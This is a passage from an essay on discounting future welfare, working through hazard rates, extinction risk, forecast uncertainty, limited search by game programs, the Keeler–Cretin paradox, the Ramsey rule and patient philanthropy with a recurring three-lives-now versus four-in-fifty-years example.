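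If each year is worth 1, the hazard rate is a constant h, and φ(x) = 1 − e^(−kx), the formula gives a discount rate of exactly h + k. An agent with h = 0.2% and k = 2.8% therefore discounts at 3%, though its utility function doesn't depend on dates. Its attitude to risk isn't extreme, since it would accept about 35 more years for certain in place of an even chance of 20 or 60.

This is a problem for the proposal to count as built in any discounting that the agent's circumstances don't explain. Someone who allowed only for the death rate would wrongly classify the remaining 2.8% as built in. Making the agent's life safer would not reveal the mistake in this example, because halving the death rate would lower the discount rate from 3% to 2.9%, just as it would for an agent with 2.8% of built-in discounting. But if both agents learned exactly how long they would live, Bommier's agent would stop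 discounting and the other would continue at 2.8%.

Real death rates vary with age, which makes the two models easier to tell apart. Bommier adjusted both so that a thirty-year-old American in 1937 would discount at 4%, and then put in the death rates of later years. By 1960, the rate had fallen to 3.75% in Yaari's model and to about 2.26% in the version of Bommier's model with the φ above. Afterwards, the rate in Bommier's model rose slightly, although people were living longer. Lower mortality at thirty reduces the discount rate in his model, but lower mortality at later ages raises it, because someone who dies at thirty then loses more.

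Bommier cites American studies in which groups with lower death rates also had lower discount rates, and the differences in discount rates were much larger than the differences in death rates. The pattern fits his model, but these groups were also richer and better educated, which could affect their choices in other ways.

The same reasoning applies to humanity if T is the date of extinction. An agent risk averse about total well-being in human history would discount later well-being at more than the hazard rate of extinction. But in the test question, even the lower break-even rate of 0.29%, for square-root utility, is above Ord's 0.18%.

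### Extinction risk inside the discount rate

The Stern Review included the risk of extinction in δ, the rate at which economic models discount well-being itself. Mintz-Woo defends this practice and generalises it to any event that meets two conditions. The event must be exogenous, meaning its probability does not depend on anything in the model, including the choice of policy. The value of what follows the event must also be the same whichever policy people chose.

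Suppose that such an event has a 10% chance of happening, and that everything after it has value X. Two policies that would otherwise be worth a and b then have expected utilities of

0.9a + 0.1X and 0.9b + 0.1X

The last terms are equal, so we only need to compare 0.9a with 0.9b, as if each policy's benefits had been discounted by 10%. This holds even if X isn't zero. On this view, extinction matters to climate policy because no climate policy can help or harm a species that has died out.

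Mintz-Woo starts with Stern's 0.1% annual risk of extinction and adds the chances that humanity will leave Earth or shelter from the climate in sealed habitats. He tentatively gives each a 1% chance by 2100, or about 0.01% a year, which brings the total to 0.12% a year. At that rate, the four later lives count as 3.77. The 0.12% rate applies only to climate policy, since different events would matter for other decisions.

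He hopes that a positive rate will also stop the interests of future people from overwhelming those of people alive now. A rate of 0.12% does little to prevent that, because a life a thousand years from now still has 30% of the weight of a present one.

He also tentatively suggests keeping the same rate beyond the next century or so, when we can no longer assign probabilities with any confidence. But if the rate comes from a hazard whose size is unknown, Sozou's and Weitzman's results imply that the discount rate should fall over longer periods.

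Derek Parfit objected that a discount rate of this kind misstates our moral view, because we would be claiming that remote harms are less important when we mean that they are less likely. Mintz-Woo replies that the rate measures only the present value of a future benefit, and that the benefit isn't discounted once it arrives. This reply works as long as everyone remembers where the rate came from, because someone who finds δ = 0.12% in a model can't tell whether it stands for a chance of extinction or a belief that later people matter less.

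John Broome would instead have economists list the possible futures, give each a probability and calculate the expected value. Mintz-Woo grants that this would be ideal but thinks it less practical, because it requires assigning a value to human extinction, which is very hard. Using a discount rate requires knowing only that this value is the same under every policy. But anyone who knows that can also leave the value out of Broome's calculation, since it cancels there too. The discount rate's advantage is therefore convenience, since economists already have models that include one.

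A fixed discount rate can't stand in for the risk of not surviving when an action changes that risk. Suppose the rescue fund's lifeboat station faces a 0.6% annual risk of the harbour silting up, and an engineer finds a design that halves the risk at no extra cost. The four later lives then count as 3.44 instead of 2.96. A fund that works with explicit probabilities will build the station, but a fund with 0.6% built into its utility function will still count those lives as 2.96 and send the boat.

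The error is larger for policies whose purpose is to prevent extinction. A programme to deflect asteroids might lower the hazard from 0.2% to 0.1% a year, raising the chance that humanity survives the next fifty years from 90.5% to 95.1%. A model that discounts at 0.2% regardless of policy omits this benefit. To include it, one has to compare a future in which humanity survives with one in which it doesn't, and so assign the value that Mintz-Woo's method was meant to avoid assigning.

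## Does a future that is hard to foresee or influence count for less?

Tyler claimed that uncertainty in general, not just the risk of dying, has an effect like discounting. Perplexed asked for a worked mathematical example. He could see that a promise to scratch someone's back next week is worth less than the same promise for tomorrow, since either person may die in between, but he did not see why other kinds of uncertainty should follow the same exponential curve. Tyler answered by describing how game-playing programs prune their searches, and admitted that this was not maths.

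Perplexed then sketched a case of his own and left it unsolved. Solving it shows that each of them was partly right.

### The go player

A man plays the board game go in a coffee shop and plans to do so forever. He gains one unit of utility for each win and loses one for each loss. A slow game takes an hour, and he wins 70% of the time. A fast one takes twenty minutes, and he wins 60% of the time. Slow play brings him 0.4 units an hour on average and fast play 0.6, so he plays fast.

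A local professional offers lessons. Each costs 50 units and a week away from the coffee shop, and turns 1% of the man's losses into wins. Suppose he plays 6,000 games a year, or 120 a week. One lesson raises his share of wins from 60% to 60.4%, and each extra win is worth two units because it replaces a loss, so the lesson brings in 48 units a year. It costs 74 units, including the 24 he would have earned playing that week. If the improvement lasts forever, the lesson pays for itself within two years and then earns an unlimited amount. The same is true of the next lesson and the one after that. As Perplexed noticed, the man should therefore keep taking lessons forever and never play again. Perplexed regarded discounting as the standard way to avoid this absurd conclusion.

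He then asked whether uncertainty could do the same work. Suppose the man has about two tiny strokes a year, each of which turns 5% of his wins into losses, and about one insight a year, which turns 10% of his losses into wins. Let p be his expected share of wins. Strokes lower it at a rate of 2 × 0.05 × p, and insights raise it at a rate of 0.1 × (1 − p), which gives

dp/dt = 0.1(1 − p) − 0.1p = 0.1 − 0.2p

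p(t) = 0.5 + (p(0) − 0.5) · e^(−0.2t)

However good he is today, he drifts towards winning half his games. A lesson changes only his starting point, p(0), so its benefit fades at 20% a year. After one year 82% of the benefit is left, and after twenty years less than 2%. The total is now finite:

∫ 48 · e^(−0.2t) dt = 48 / 0.2 = 240 units

The first lesson is still worth taking, even though it loses him 74 units. But lessons help him less as he improves, and if he were winning 90% of his games, another one would gain him 60 units and lose him 146. He should therefore stop taking lessons at some point and play, although his utility function contains no discounting.

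A win in year 20 still counts in full, so he would be indifferent between an extra win today and one in twenty years. But the effect of today's lesson on his games will have faded by then. A lesson taken in year 20 would have its full effect on that year's games. It would be worth about 300 units, more than a lesson now, because by then he will be losing more often.

A second man has no strokes or insights, but he has a built-in discount rate of 20%. Like the first man, he values a lesson today at 240 units, but he values the same lesson in year 20 at only about 4. He discounts whatever happens in year 20, whereas the first man discounts only the effect his present actions can have on it.

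Perplexed suspected that this kind of uncertainty would not justify discounting, though he said he had not done the maths. He was right about wins, but not about lessons. The benefit of a lesson fades because a stroke destroys some of the wins that the lesson gave the man, and an insight would have given him some of those wins anyway. Tyler's diagnosis therefore needs correcting too, because the fading is not caused by uncertainty. If the strokes and insights came on dates that the man knew in advance, 81% of the benefit would be left after a year instead of 82%.

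### Effects that do not last

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses the same mechanism in a general model. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future, and he asks whether this view holds given how poorly we can predict those effects. He focuses on attempts to put the world into a better state that will last, such as a reformed institution or the continued existence of civilisation.

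Two kinds of event can cancel such an attempt. The world may fall out of the better state in spite of what we did, or it may enter that state without our help. After either kind of event, our action no longer makes any difference. Let r be the combined rate of these "nullifying events", p the amount by which the action raises the chance of the better state at the start, and v(t) how much better that state is at time t. The expected value of the action is then

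EV = p · ∫ v(t) · e^(−rt) dt

where the integral runs until the universe, or the Earth, can no longer support intelligent life.

The factor e^(−rt) is the probability that nothing has cancelled the action's effect by time t. It resembles a discount function, but Tarsney gives equal weight to well-being at every date. Suppose a parliament passes a safety law. Later parliaments have a 1% chance each year of repealing it, and would otherwise have had a 3% chance each year of passing it themselves. The expected effect of passing the law then fades at 4% a year, and three quarters of the fading comes from the chance of a good event, a later parliament passing the law anyway. In the go player's case, strokes and insights contribute 10 percentage points each, whereas with survival risk only bad events count.

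Tyler listed poor foresight and weak influence as separate causes of discounting. Tarsney also distinguishes them, and thinks ignorance is the real obstacle. Someone who knew the objective chances of every outcome of every action could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade them to follow it. Ordinary people lack this knowledge. In Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years ahead. Tarsney adds that it stayed above chance, and that he knows of no comparable set of forecasts covering a century or more.

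To see how much fading matters, he compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is public health work in poor countries, which he values at 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe, for which he counts only benefits more than a thousand years away. He chooses a deliberately pessimistic estimate of p, assuming that all of humanity's labour for a thousand years would raise humanity's chance of surviving that long by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour. This makes p equal to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The table gives the value of reducing the risk as a multiple of the value of the public health work.

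| Nullifying events | If humanity stays on Earth | If humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| one in 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| one in 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| one in 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| one in 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| one in 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

The longtermist option is better when r is below about 0.0135% a year if humanity settles other stars, or below about 0.0000012% a year if it stays on Earth. These thresholds depend heavily on the other assumptions. If $1 million could lower the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system came to support a hundred times as much well-being as it does now, the threshold for an Earth-bound civilisation would rise to about 0.6% a year.

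Any constant rate of fading eventually outweighs the growth of an expanding civilisation, because the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time while e^(−rt) shrinks exponentially. With one nullifying event every 100,000 years, nearly all of the expected value arrives within the next one or two million years. A maximiser may therefore have little reason to plan for later periods, even though it cares about them just as much as earlier ones.

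Nobody knows the rate r, and allowing for this uncertainty raises the expected value of the longtermist option, because low rates dominate the average, as they did with unknown hazards. Tarsney warns that the case for that option may then depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and some people think it is fanatical to act on such probabilities.

Some effects do not fade. Tarsney imagines a society whose moral values are equally likely to get one step better or one step worse in each period. Anyone who improves them by one step today raises their expected level by one step at every later date. After a thousand periods nobody can predict where the society will be, but the expected effect of that improvement is still one step. The go player's skill behaves differently because strokes set him back more when he is winning and insights help him more when he is losing, so both push him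 back towards an even record. Whether an effect fades depends on whether something returns the world to the path it would otherwise have taken, which unpredictability alone does not do.

### Forecasts that deserve less trust

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) shows how uncertainty about the size of an action's lasting effect can make a perfectly patient agent look impatient.

Their agent imagines a future event and forms an impression, s, of its value. The impression equals the true value, u, plus an error that is zero on average, and the errors are larger for more distant events. The agent also knows how events of this kind usually turn out. Their values have a mean of μ and a variance of σ_u². If the values and errors follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives the agent's best estimate:

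E[u | s] = μ + D(t) · (s − μ), where D(t) = 1 / (1 + σ²(t)/σ_u²)

Here σ²(t) is the variance of the error for an event t years away. The agent moves its impression part of the way back to the usual value, and moves it further when the error is likely to be large. If the variance of the error grows in proportion to t, then

D(t) = 1/(1 + ct)

where c is the error variance for an event one year away, divided by σ_u². This is the hyperbolic curve again, although the agent has no time preference and nothing threatens the later good.

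Suppose the rescue fund's impression is that a project will save four people fifty years from now. If projects of this kind save nobody on average (some do harm) and c is 1%, the fund's best estimate is 4/1.5, or about 2.67, so it would rather save three people today.

The direction of the adjustment depends on the usual value. If similar projects saved six people on average, the same impression of four would rise to 6 − 2/1.5, or about 4.67, and the fund would wait. Gabaix and Laibson call this "anti-discounting". They expect usual values to be near zero in many cases, partly because good and bad events are both common, and partly because even a pleasant plan takes time that could be spent on something else. That seems plausible for many everyday choices, but it is an empirical claim that does not follow from maximising expected utility.

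Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving would cost 2 units and hitting the hole would cost 4. Most potholes are small, with an average cost of 1, and the driver's view is so poor that D is only 0.1. On average, drivers in this position estimate the damage at 1.3 units, so they drive on and hit the hole. Someone who knew how deep the hole was might conclude that the drivers cared too little about the future. Gabaix and Laibson prove more generally that an observer who assumes these agents have a discount function, and estimates it from their choices, will recover D(t).

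Gabaix and Laibson's result also supports Perplexed's doubt about the exponential curve. D(t) is exponential only if the variance of the errors grows exponentially with distance in time, which they consider an implausibly strong assumption.

These agents reverse their choices as hyperbolic discounters do, but only an observer who already knows the true values can predict the reversal. An agent that expected its estimate to fall next year would lower it now. It therefore has no reason to commit to a choice in advance, because it will have better information later.

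Better foresight should make such agents more patient. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden in which monkeys did two computer tasks with the same timing. The monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract task, but very little in a foraging task. A fixed preference for earlier rewards would not explain the difference, though the tasks may have differed in other ways that affected the monkeys' choices.

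### Programs that stop looking

Tyler's chess programs have a more drastic kind of poor foresight. A program with little computing power looks only a few moves ahead. It falls for sacrifices, in which an opponent gives up a piece for a later advantage, and it misses good sacrifices of its own. It may promote a pawn too soon because its search does not reach better sequences in which promotion comes later. Tyler said that such programs often behave as if they valued short-term gains over long-term results, and that they become more far-sighted with more resources.

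If a planner gives no value to anything beyond its search limit, its discount function is 1 up to the limit and 0 afterwards. A planner with a thirty-year limit would save three people today rather than four thousand people fifty years from now.

Perplexed objected that the aim in chess is to win, whether in five moves or fifty, so the game cannot show whether an agent should care less about later goods. He also said that a chess program that stops searching still has to score the position it has reached, and that the score should estimate everything that follows. Nobody would endure years of schooling if they judged their lifetime's pleasure from the first few years alone. He said that when he is short of computing power, he uses a less accurate method rather than ignoring the later part of the problem.

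Tyler replied that the estimates are bad because resources are limited, and that nobody has enough of them to look 150 moves ahead in a game of go. But bad estimates do not always favour the present. A go program that overrated the long-term value of attacking positions would make too many sacrifices. Limited search favours the present when the program gives nearly the same score to all the futures it can't examine, because it can then tell its options apart only by their near-term effects.

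Gabaix and Laibson's second model describes this more precisely. The value of a future event is the sum of N components. The agent has time to imagine only n of them and assumes the rest are average. Its estimate therefore reflects, on average, only n/N of the difference between this event and a typical one, so D(t) = n/N. Suppose there are 100 components, and imagining each one takes one mental step per year ahead. With 1,000 steps, the agent can imagine all the components of an event up to ten years away, but only 20 components of an event fifty years away, so D(50) = 0.2.

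In this model, an agent cares about all dates equally, but distant events take more effort to imagine. Under fairly ordinary assumptions about the benefits of accuracy, it is best for the agent to spend less effort on them. Limited resources can therefore lead an agent to neglect the future, as Tyler said. Perplexed had argued the reverse, that agents fail to predict the distant future because they are indifferent to it.

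Some of Tyler's evidence was weaker. He mentioned that chess programs choose a checkmate in twenty moves over one in a hundred. Limited search can't explain why a program chooses the faster of two checkmates it has already found. Programmers must have made it favour faster checkmates, or the choice must follow from some risk in delay.

A program with limited search may not maximise expected utility at all. Perplexed noted that decision theory usually assumes an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and such an agent would already know how the game should end. Tyler answered that a working program is itself a good model of decisions under limited resources. That is true, and every real agent has such limits. But this kind of discounting comes from falling short of the theory's ideal, so it would shrink as the agent came closer to maximising expected utility.

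### Probability or date

Parfit's objection to including extinction risk in a discount rate also applies here, and he repeated it in a 1992 essay with the economist Tyler Cowen. The objection is that we should discount effects for being unlikely, and that how far off they are is at best a rough guide to their probability, and often a bad one.

Discounting all effects by 1% a year for uncertainty would discount some far too much and others too little, because how likely an effect is doesn't depend only on how far away it is. Sealing a waste store that will certainly leak in 2076 is a surer way to save lives than sending a rescue boat into a storm tonight. Tarsney says that if he buried a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, he could be fairly confident that it would still be there in a million years. A reform that depends on one popular minister, however, may not last until the next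 election.

Uncertainty can also leave expected value unchanged. If a later rescue is equally likely to save two, four or six people, it saves four on average, and a maximiser whose utility is linear in lives should value it the same as a certain rescue of four. If utility is the square root of the number saved, the spread lowers expected utility from 2 to about 1.95, which is still more than the 1.73 from saving three people for certain. This loss comes from risk aversion and would be the same if the uncertain rescue happened today.

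This is consistent with Gabaix and Laibson, whose agent marks down forecasts even though the errors are zero on average, because the two results rely on different averages. Even if the forecasts for projects that will save four people average four, the projects forecast to save four need not save four on average. If most projects achieve little, many of those forecasts will belong to ordinary projects that someone overrated, so the fund should expect fewer than four lives from such a forecast. Once it has made that correction, it should not mark the estimate down again for being fifty years away.

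The size of the correction depends on how reliable the forecast is, so a careful engineering forecast for 2076 may need less correction than a guess about next month. Gabaix and Laibson likewise say that their kind of discounting would vanish if agents were fully informed, and that it gives no reason to think that later goods matter less.

Discounting for improbability also requires probabilities that the agent can seriously believe. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) considers someone who gets the same utility from each block of chocolate but would rather have one block today than two in a week. If their only reason were that they might not live to eat the chocolate, they would have to believe they had at least a 50% chance of dying within the week.

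As Pettigrew explains, Parfit thought it irrational to discount a good merely because it is further away in time. But he thought people could be justified in caring less about their distant future selves, because those selves may share few of their present memories, hopes and beliefs. This reason tends to grow stronger with time, but it would not apply to someone who barely changed in thirty years.

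### Four lives that are certain

Both rescues in the test question are certain, so none of this lowers the value of the later one. No event can cancel the effect, so r is zero, and the forecast has no error, so D(50) is 1. Even a planner with limited foresight knows the outcome. The answer would be the same if the four lives were five hundred years away.

A small change to the assumptions can reverse the answer. Suppose the agent can either save three people today or seal the leaking waste store, and there is a 30% chance that someone else will seal it in time if the agent does not. Sealing it ensures that four people are saved in 2076. Saving the three today leads to 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.2 lives saved on average, so the agent should save the three. The agent still counts the lives in 2076 in full, but sealing the store would add only 2.8 of them on average because someone else might seal it anyway.

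Someone who is told that the four will certainly be saved, but still chooses the three, may not have accepted the stipulation. Few real promises about 2076 are certain, and someone used to such promises may allow for failure without noticing. They need only think the later rescue is less than 75% likely to choose the three, and that is much easier to believe than a 50% chance of dying within a week. Their answer is therefore weak evidence of built-in discounting unless we also ask how likely they think the rescue is.

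## Can maximising expected utility favour waiting instead?

Tyler's four causes of discounting all lead an agent to favour the present. But money can grow while an agent waits, so an agent that gives every date equal weight may do more good by helping later.

Suppose the rescue fund has just enough money to save three people today, but could invest it at 2% a year after inflation. Compounded annually, the money grows to 2.69 times its original value in fifty years. If saving a life costs the same in 2076 as it does now, the fund can then save about eight people. Nora, who counts lives equally at all dates, would invest. Dan would too, because at his rate of 1%, eight lives in fifty years count as much as 4.9 lives today.

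The cost of saving a life may rise in the meantime. If the money earns i a year and the cost rises by c a year, the sum that saves three people today will, after T years, save

3 · ((1 + i) / (1 + c))^T

people. This is more than three whenever i is greater than c, before we allow for any risk of losing the money. With a return of 2%, the fund can save 4.9 people in fifty years if the cost rises by 1% a year, but only 1.8 if it rises by 3%. The four later lives in the test question are what the fund could save if its return exceeded the growth in cost by about 0.575 percentage points, which is the break-even rate again.

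### The Keeler–Cretin paradox

If waiting a year always saves more people, an agent that only counts lives should always wait another year, and so never save anyone. A version of this problem arises for planners who discount money but not lives. Health economists call it the Keeler–Cretin paradox, after Keeler and Cretin's *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* (1983).

Suppose a programme costs $3 million and saves three people, and the planner discounts costs at 3% a year but does not discount lives. The programme costs $1 million per life if it runs today. If the planner postpones it for a year, the present value of its cost falls to $2.91 million, or $971,000 per life. A delay of fifty years lowers the cost per life to $228,000, and a delay of a century to $52,000. Keeler and Cretin conclude that such programmes are "always improved by delay", as long as the ability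 to save lives does not decline too quickly. They used this to argue for discounting lives and money at the same rate. If the planner discounts both at 3%, the cost per life is $1 million whenever the programme runs, so postponing it gains nothing.

Viscusi, in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, uses a similar example to argue for discounting lives. If $100 million saves 33 people this year, the same money invested at 3% will save 34 next year. Viscusi also finds it anomalous that, without discounting, saving 34 people in a century is better than saving 33 now. But this comparison is the test question with different numbers, and someone who thinks dates don't matter will accept the result.

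Setting the discount rate on lives equal to the return on money also has odd results. Suppose someone discovered a safe investment that doubled in value every year. The planner would have to conclude that a life next year was worth half a life today, although nothing about the people had changed. We can use the return on money to work out how many lives we can save later in exchange for one now, but not how much each of those lives matters.

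Some economists reply that the paradox assumes a fixed money value for health. *Discounting for health effects in cost-benefit and cost-effectiveness analysis*, a 2001 paper, argues that if this value is rising, one valid way to account for the rise is to discount amounts of health at a lower rate than costs. *Differential discounting in the economic evaluation of healthcare programs* adds that the usual objections to separate rates, including the paradox and Viscusi's argument, all depend on the value staying constant. Suppose a life is worth $5 million today, and that this value grows by 2.5% a year as people become richer. Discounting the money value of a life in 2076 at 4% gives about $2.4 million. Discounting the life itself at 1.5%, and valuing it at today's $5 million, also gives about $2.4 million.

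Those are close to the rates in Dutch guidelines, which discount costs at 4% and health at 1.5%, according to *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research*. With these rates, a ten-year delay lowers the cost per life in the $3 million programme from $1 million to $784,000, so the delay seems to be an improvement. But if each life is worth $5 million today, the programme's benefits exceed its costs by $12 million if it runs now and by only $10.9 million if it runs in ten years. A planner who compares net benefits would therefore start at once. This argument against waiting fails if the planner gives lives a discount rate of zero, because delay then lowers the cost without reducing the benefit.

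A rising value of health doesn't give the rescue fund a reason to hurry either. The fund isn't trading lives for money to spend on itself, so it needs to know what a life will cost to save, not what people would pay for one. Claxton, Asaria and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for Timing when Assessing Health-Related Policies*, keep these two quantities apart. They argue that a health service which moves money between years is in effect moving health between years, and they derive a discount rate for health from the terms of that exchange:

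r_h = r_s − g_k

Here r_s is the rate at which the government can borrow or save, and g_k is the yearly growth in what the health service must spend to gain one more unit of health. If r_s is 3% and g_k is 1%, the discount rate for health, r_h, is 2%. r_h is positive exactly when the return on money exceeds the growth in cost, which is also the condition for waiting.

Claxton and colleagues distinguish this rate from pure time preference. They read it as the preference a government reveals when it sets its health budgets expecting such returns and costs. At 2%, saving three lives now is as good as saving about eight in fifty years. A government that gave every date equal weight would prefer to save the eight, so it should move money from current to later budgets. As it did so, the cost of saving a life now would tend to fall, because the government would cut its least effective programmes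 first. The cost of saving one later would tend to rise, as it ran out of cheap ways to help. The government should stop moving money when the cost of saving a life was growing as fast as the money it had set aside.

Waiting can stop being worthwhile if the cost of saving a person starts to grow faster than the fund. Suppose the fund earns 2% a year, while the cost's growth rate starts at 1% a year and rises by 0.02 percentage points every year. The growth rate reaches 2% in year 50, when the fund can save 3.85 people. By year 100 the fund can save only three, so a neutral agent should act in year 50. The paradox arises only if the fund's return stays above the cost's growth rate for ever.

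Health economists have not settled the matter. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, an overview of how they measure health, reports that most guidelines recommend discounting health at between 1.5% and 5%, and that some economists think the paradox has little practical significance. WHO-CHOICE, a World Health Organization project that compares the cost-effectiveness of treatments, publishes one set of results that discounts both costs and health at 3%, and another that discounts costs at 3% but doesn't discount health. *Methods for the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Interventions for Priority Setting* explains that WHO-CHOICE did this to avoid taking sides.

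### The Ramsey rule and the value of later goods

An agent that cares about consumption can face the same temptation to wait. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek describe someone who doesn't mind when they enjoy their resources and whose unused resources keep growing. This growth gives them a reason to invest. But extra consumption loses value as they grow richer, so they shouldn't invest everything and consume as little as possible, which would make them "fabulously rich while living in abject poverty".

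The formula r = δ + ηg, which economists call the Ramsey rule, allows maximising expected utility to favour waiting. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by about η%, so if consumption grows at rate g, an extra unit in t years is worth e^(−ηgt) times as much as one now. Built-in discounting multiplies this by e^(−δt), so the two rates, δ and ηg, add up to r.

Someone with δ = 0 should save more as long as the interest rate is higher than ηg. Saving more increases their later consumption relative to their present consumption, which raises g until ηg equals the interest rate. If the interest rate is 3% and η is 1.5, they should save enough for their consumption to grow by 2% a year. They therefore have a reason to consume something now even without a preference for the present.

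With δ at zero, r can have either sign. Suppose the test question's choice were between three sacks of rice now and four in fifty years, each for an average person. With η at 1.5 and consumption growing 2% a year, the four later sacks count as 0.89 of a sack now. If consumption doesn't grow, they count as four. If it shrinks by 1% a year, r is −1.5% and they count as 8.5, because the recipients will be poorer and need them more. A neutral agent prefers the three sacks now if it expects consumption to grow more than about 0.38% a year.

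None of this applies directly to lives. A rich person gains less from a sack of rice than a poor person does, but an agent whose utility is linear in lives gives equal weight to saving either of them. The fund's values also don't prevent it from waiting, because its utility is linear in this way. If its utility rose with the square root of the number of lives saved in each decade, it would have reason to spread its rescues across decades, much as Ramsey's saver spreads consumption.

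Some people think that benefits to the better-off matter less, even when they produce as much well-being. On this view, a life saved in 2076 might count for less because the person will have a better life anyway. Economists have often tried to express this concern for equality through η. William Nordhaus treated η as measuring aversion to inequality between generations and favoured a fairly high value. Nicholas Stern and Chris Taylor replied that at η = 3, it would be worth taking money from a rich person to help someone with a fifth of their resources even if over 99% of it were lost. An extra dollar would do 5³, or 125, times as much good for the poorer person. They asked whether Nordhaus supported that much redistribution among people alive today.

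Beard and Kaczmarek argue that η should measure only how quickly consumption loses its power to produce well-being, and that any concern for equality belongs in δ. But a discount applied because later generations will be better off still depends on how well off they are, and it would change sign if they were worse off. Including it in δ hides that dependence. Parfit objected that such a discount also applies to the well-being of people who will be poor in a rich future. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that these people's rich contemporaries will be better placed to help them than we are. That may be a reason to leave the task to those contemporaries, but it doesn't make poor people's well-being less important.

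### Patient philanthropy

The economist Philip Trammell argues that donors who give equal weight to all dates should usually invest their money, perhaps for centuries. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he says that a high return isn't enough to justify this, because helping people may become more expensive too. But he argues that interest rates tend to exceed the rate at which helping people becomes more expensive, because most investors are impatient.

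Suppose an investment pays 6% a year, and producing a given amount of well-being becomes 4% more expensive each year because people are getting richer. If investors gave equal weight to well-being next year, they would gain by saving more, which would push the interest rate down towards 4%. If the rate stays at 6%, they must be discounting their own later well-being, or that of their descendants, by about 2% a year. In the Ramsey rule, ηg is then 4% and δ is 2%. A donor whose own δ is zero can do almost 2% more good by waiting a year, and nearly seven times as much good by waiting a century. This advantage exists because other people discount later well-being, and it would disappear if everyone's δ were zero.

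Trammell accepts an exception for poor countries growing faster than the interest rate, where a donor should give now instead of in a few years. But he thinks such growth can't last, since countries that catch up will eventually grow no faster than the rest of the world. To show how far compounding could go, he compares giving money to the world's poorest people today with investing it for 279 years and then giving it to investors in rich countries. At 2% growth, those investors would be about 250 times richer than today's, but a fund earning 4.4% would have grown about 165,000-fold. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, the later gift does more good unless a dollar today helps the poorest over 660 times as much as it helps a rich-country investor. Trammell doesn't recommend such a gift, and the example assumes that more consumption would still benefit people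 vastly richer than anyone today, which nobody has observed.

His conclusion also depends on what other donors do. In the simplest cases in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021), patient donors spend nothing at first and impatient donors spend nothing later. Patient donors can wait because others are already funding the cause. Once patient donors control a large share of the cause's funding, they should begin to spend, so Trammell's conclusion does not lead to the paradox of waiting for ever.

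Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that the cost of saving a life may rise faster than invested money grows. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million people today. Invested at 7% for a century, it becomes $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries are then as rich as the United States is now, and saving a life costs $7.5 million, that sum saves only about 1.2 million people. This assumes the cost grows by about 7.5% a year. If it rose to less than about $4.8 million, waiting would save more people, and Bouchard acknowledges that the comparison is very sensitive to such assumptions. The cost could also fall for a time. Trammell mentioned that the cost of saving a life through the top charity recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, fell from about $3,400 to about $2,000 when GiveWell found a better charity.

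Another objection is that the poor could invest the money themselves. If a donor gave them the $10 billion now and they put it in the same fund, they would also have $8.68 trillion in a century. They would probably rather spend much of the $10 billion on food, shelter and medicine, and Bouchard thinks donors should respect this. Trammell replied that people care less about their descendants than a neutral donor would, so doing what is best for them and their descendants requires more patience than they would choose. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only donors who already reject built-in discounting and are willing to overrule recipients who accept it.

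### What the people saved today go on to do

People saved today can work, bring up children and help others during the fifty years when the fund would otherwise be earning interest. Suppose each person saved leads, on average, to half a further life saved in that time, perhaps because some become nurses. Saving three people today then saves 4.5 lives in total by 2076, which is more than four.

The people saved in 2076 will help others too, so the count should continue past that year. Suppose each total grows by half every fifty years. By 2126, the three people saved early will have become 6.75, and the four saved in 2076 will have become 6. The early rescue stays ahead as long as the fifty-year multiplier is above 4/3, or about 0.575% growth a year. But if the fund can earn 2% a year and save eight people in 2076, they will have become about twelve by 2126, and the fund should wait. Saving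 people early is also an investment, so the fund has to compare the growth in the number of people helped with the return on money.

Estimating that growth is hard. If a rescued nurse fills a post that another nurse would have taken, much of her work would have happened without the rescue. Tarsney's model allows for the effects of a rescue to fade in this way. People saved in 2076 may also be more productive than people today, and so help more people over the following fifty years. Survivors may also have children, who are new lives rather than rescued ones, so an agent must decide whether, and how much, new lives count.

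Because of these effects, "three lives today" doesn't fully describe an outcome. The history that begins with three rescues also includes everything the three people go on to do. An agent that counts only the rescues it carries out values that history at 3. One that counts every life saved as a result, up to 2076, values it at 4.5, and one that counts years lived by descendants gives it some other value. None of these agents has to discount anything, and someone who prefers the three lives today may do so because they expect more than three people to benefit.

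### The sign of derived discounting

A neutral fund that can choose when to spend its money has to weigh four rates. Let i be the return, c the growth in the cost of saving a life, h the hazard rate of losing the fund, and k the rate at which the good done by an early rescue grows. If all four are constant, the fund should wait when

i > c + h + k

With i at 2%, c at 1%, h at 0.2% and k at 0.5%, the money for three rescues would save 4.48 people on average in fifty years, while saving three people today would lead to 3.85 lives saved by then, so the fund should wait. If c is 1.5% instead, waiting saves only 3.49, and the fund should act now. Raising c by half a percentage point therefore reverses the decision, and nobody can forecast c for fifty years.

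Tyler was therefore right that an agent can work out for itself how to allow for time, but it need not end up favouring the present. When the return is high enough, an agent with no preference about dates expects to save more people by waiting, so it will act as if it cared more about the future.

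## Does an endless future force a maximiser to discount?

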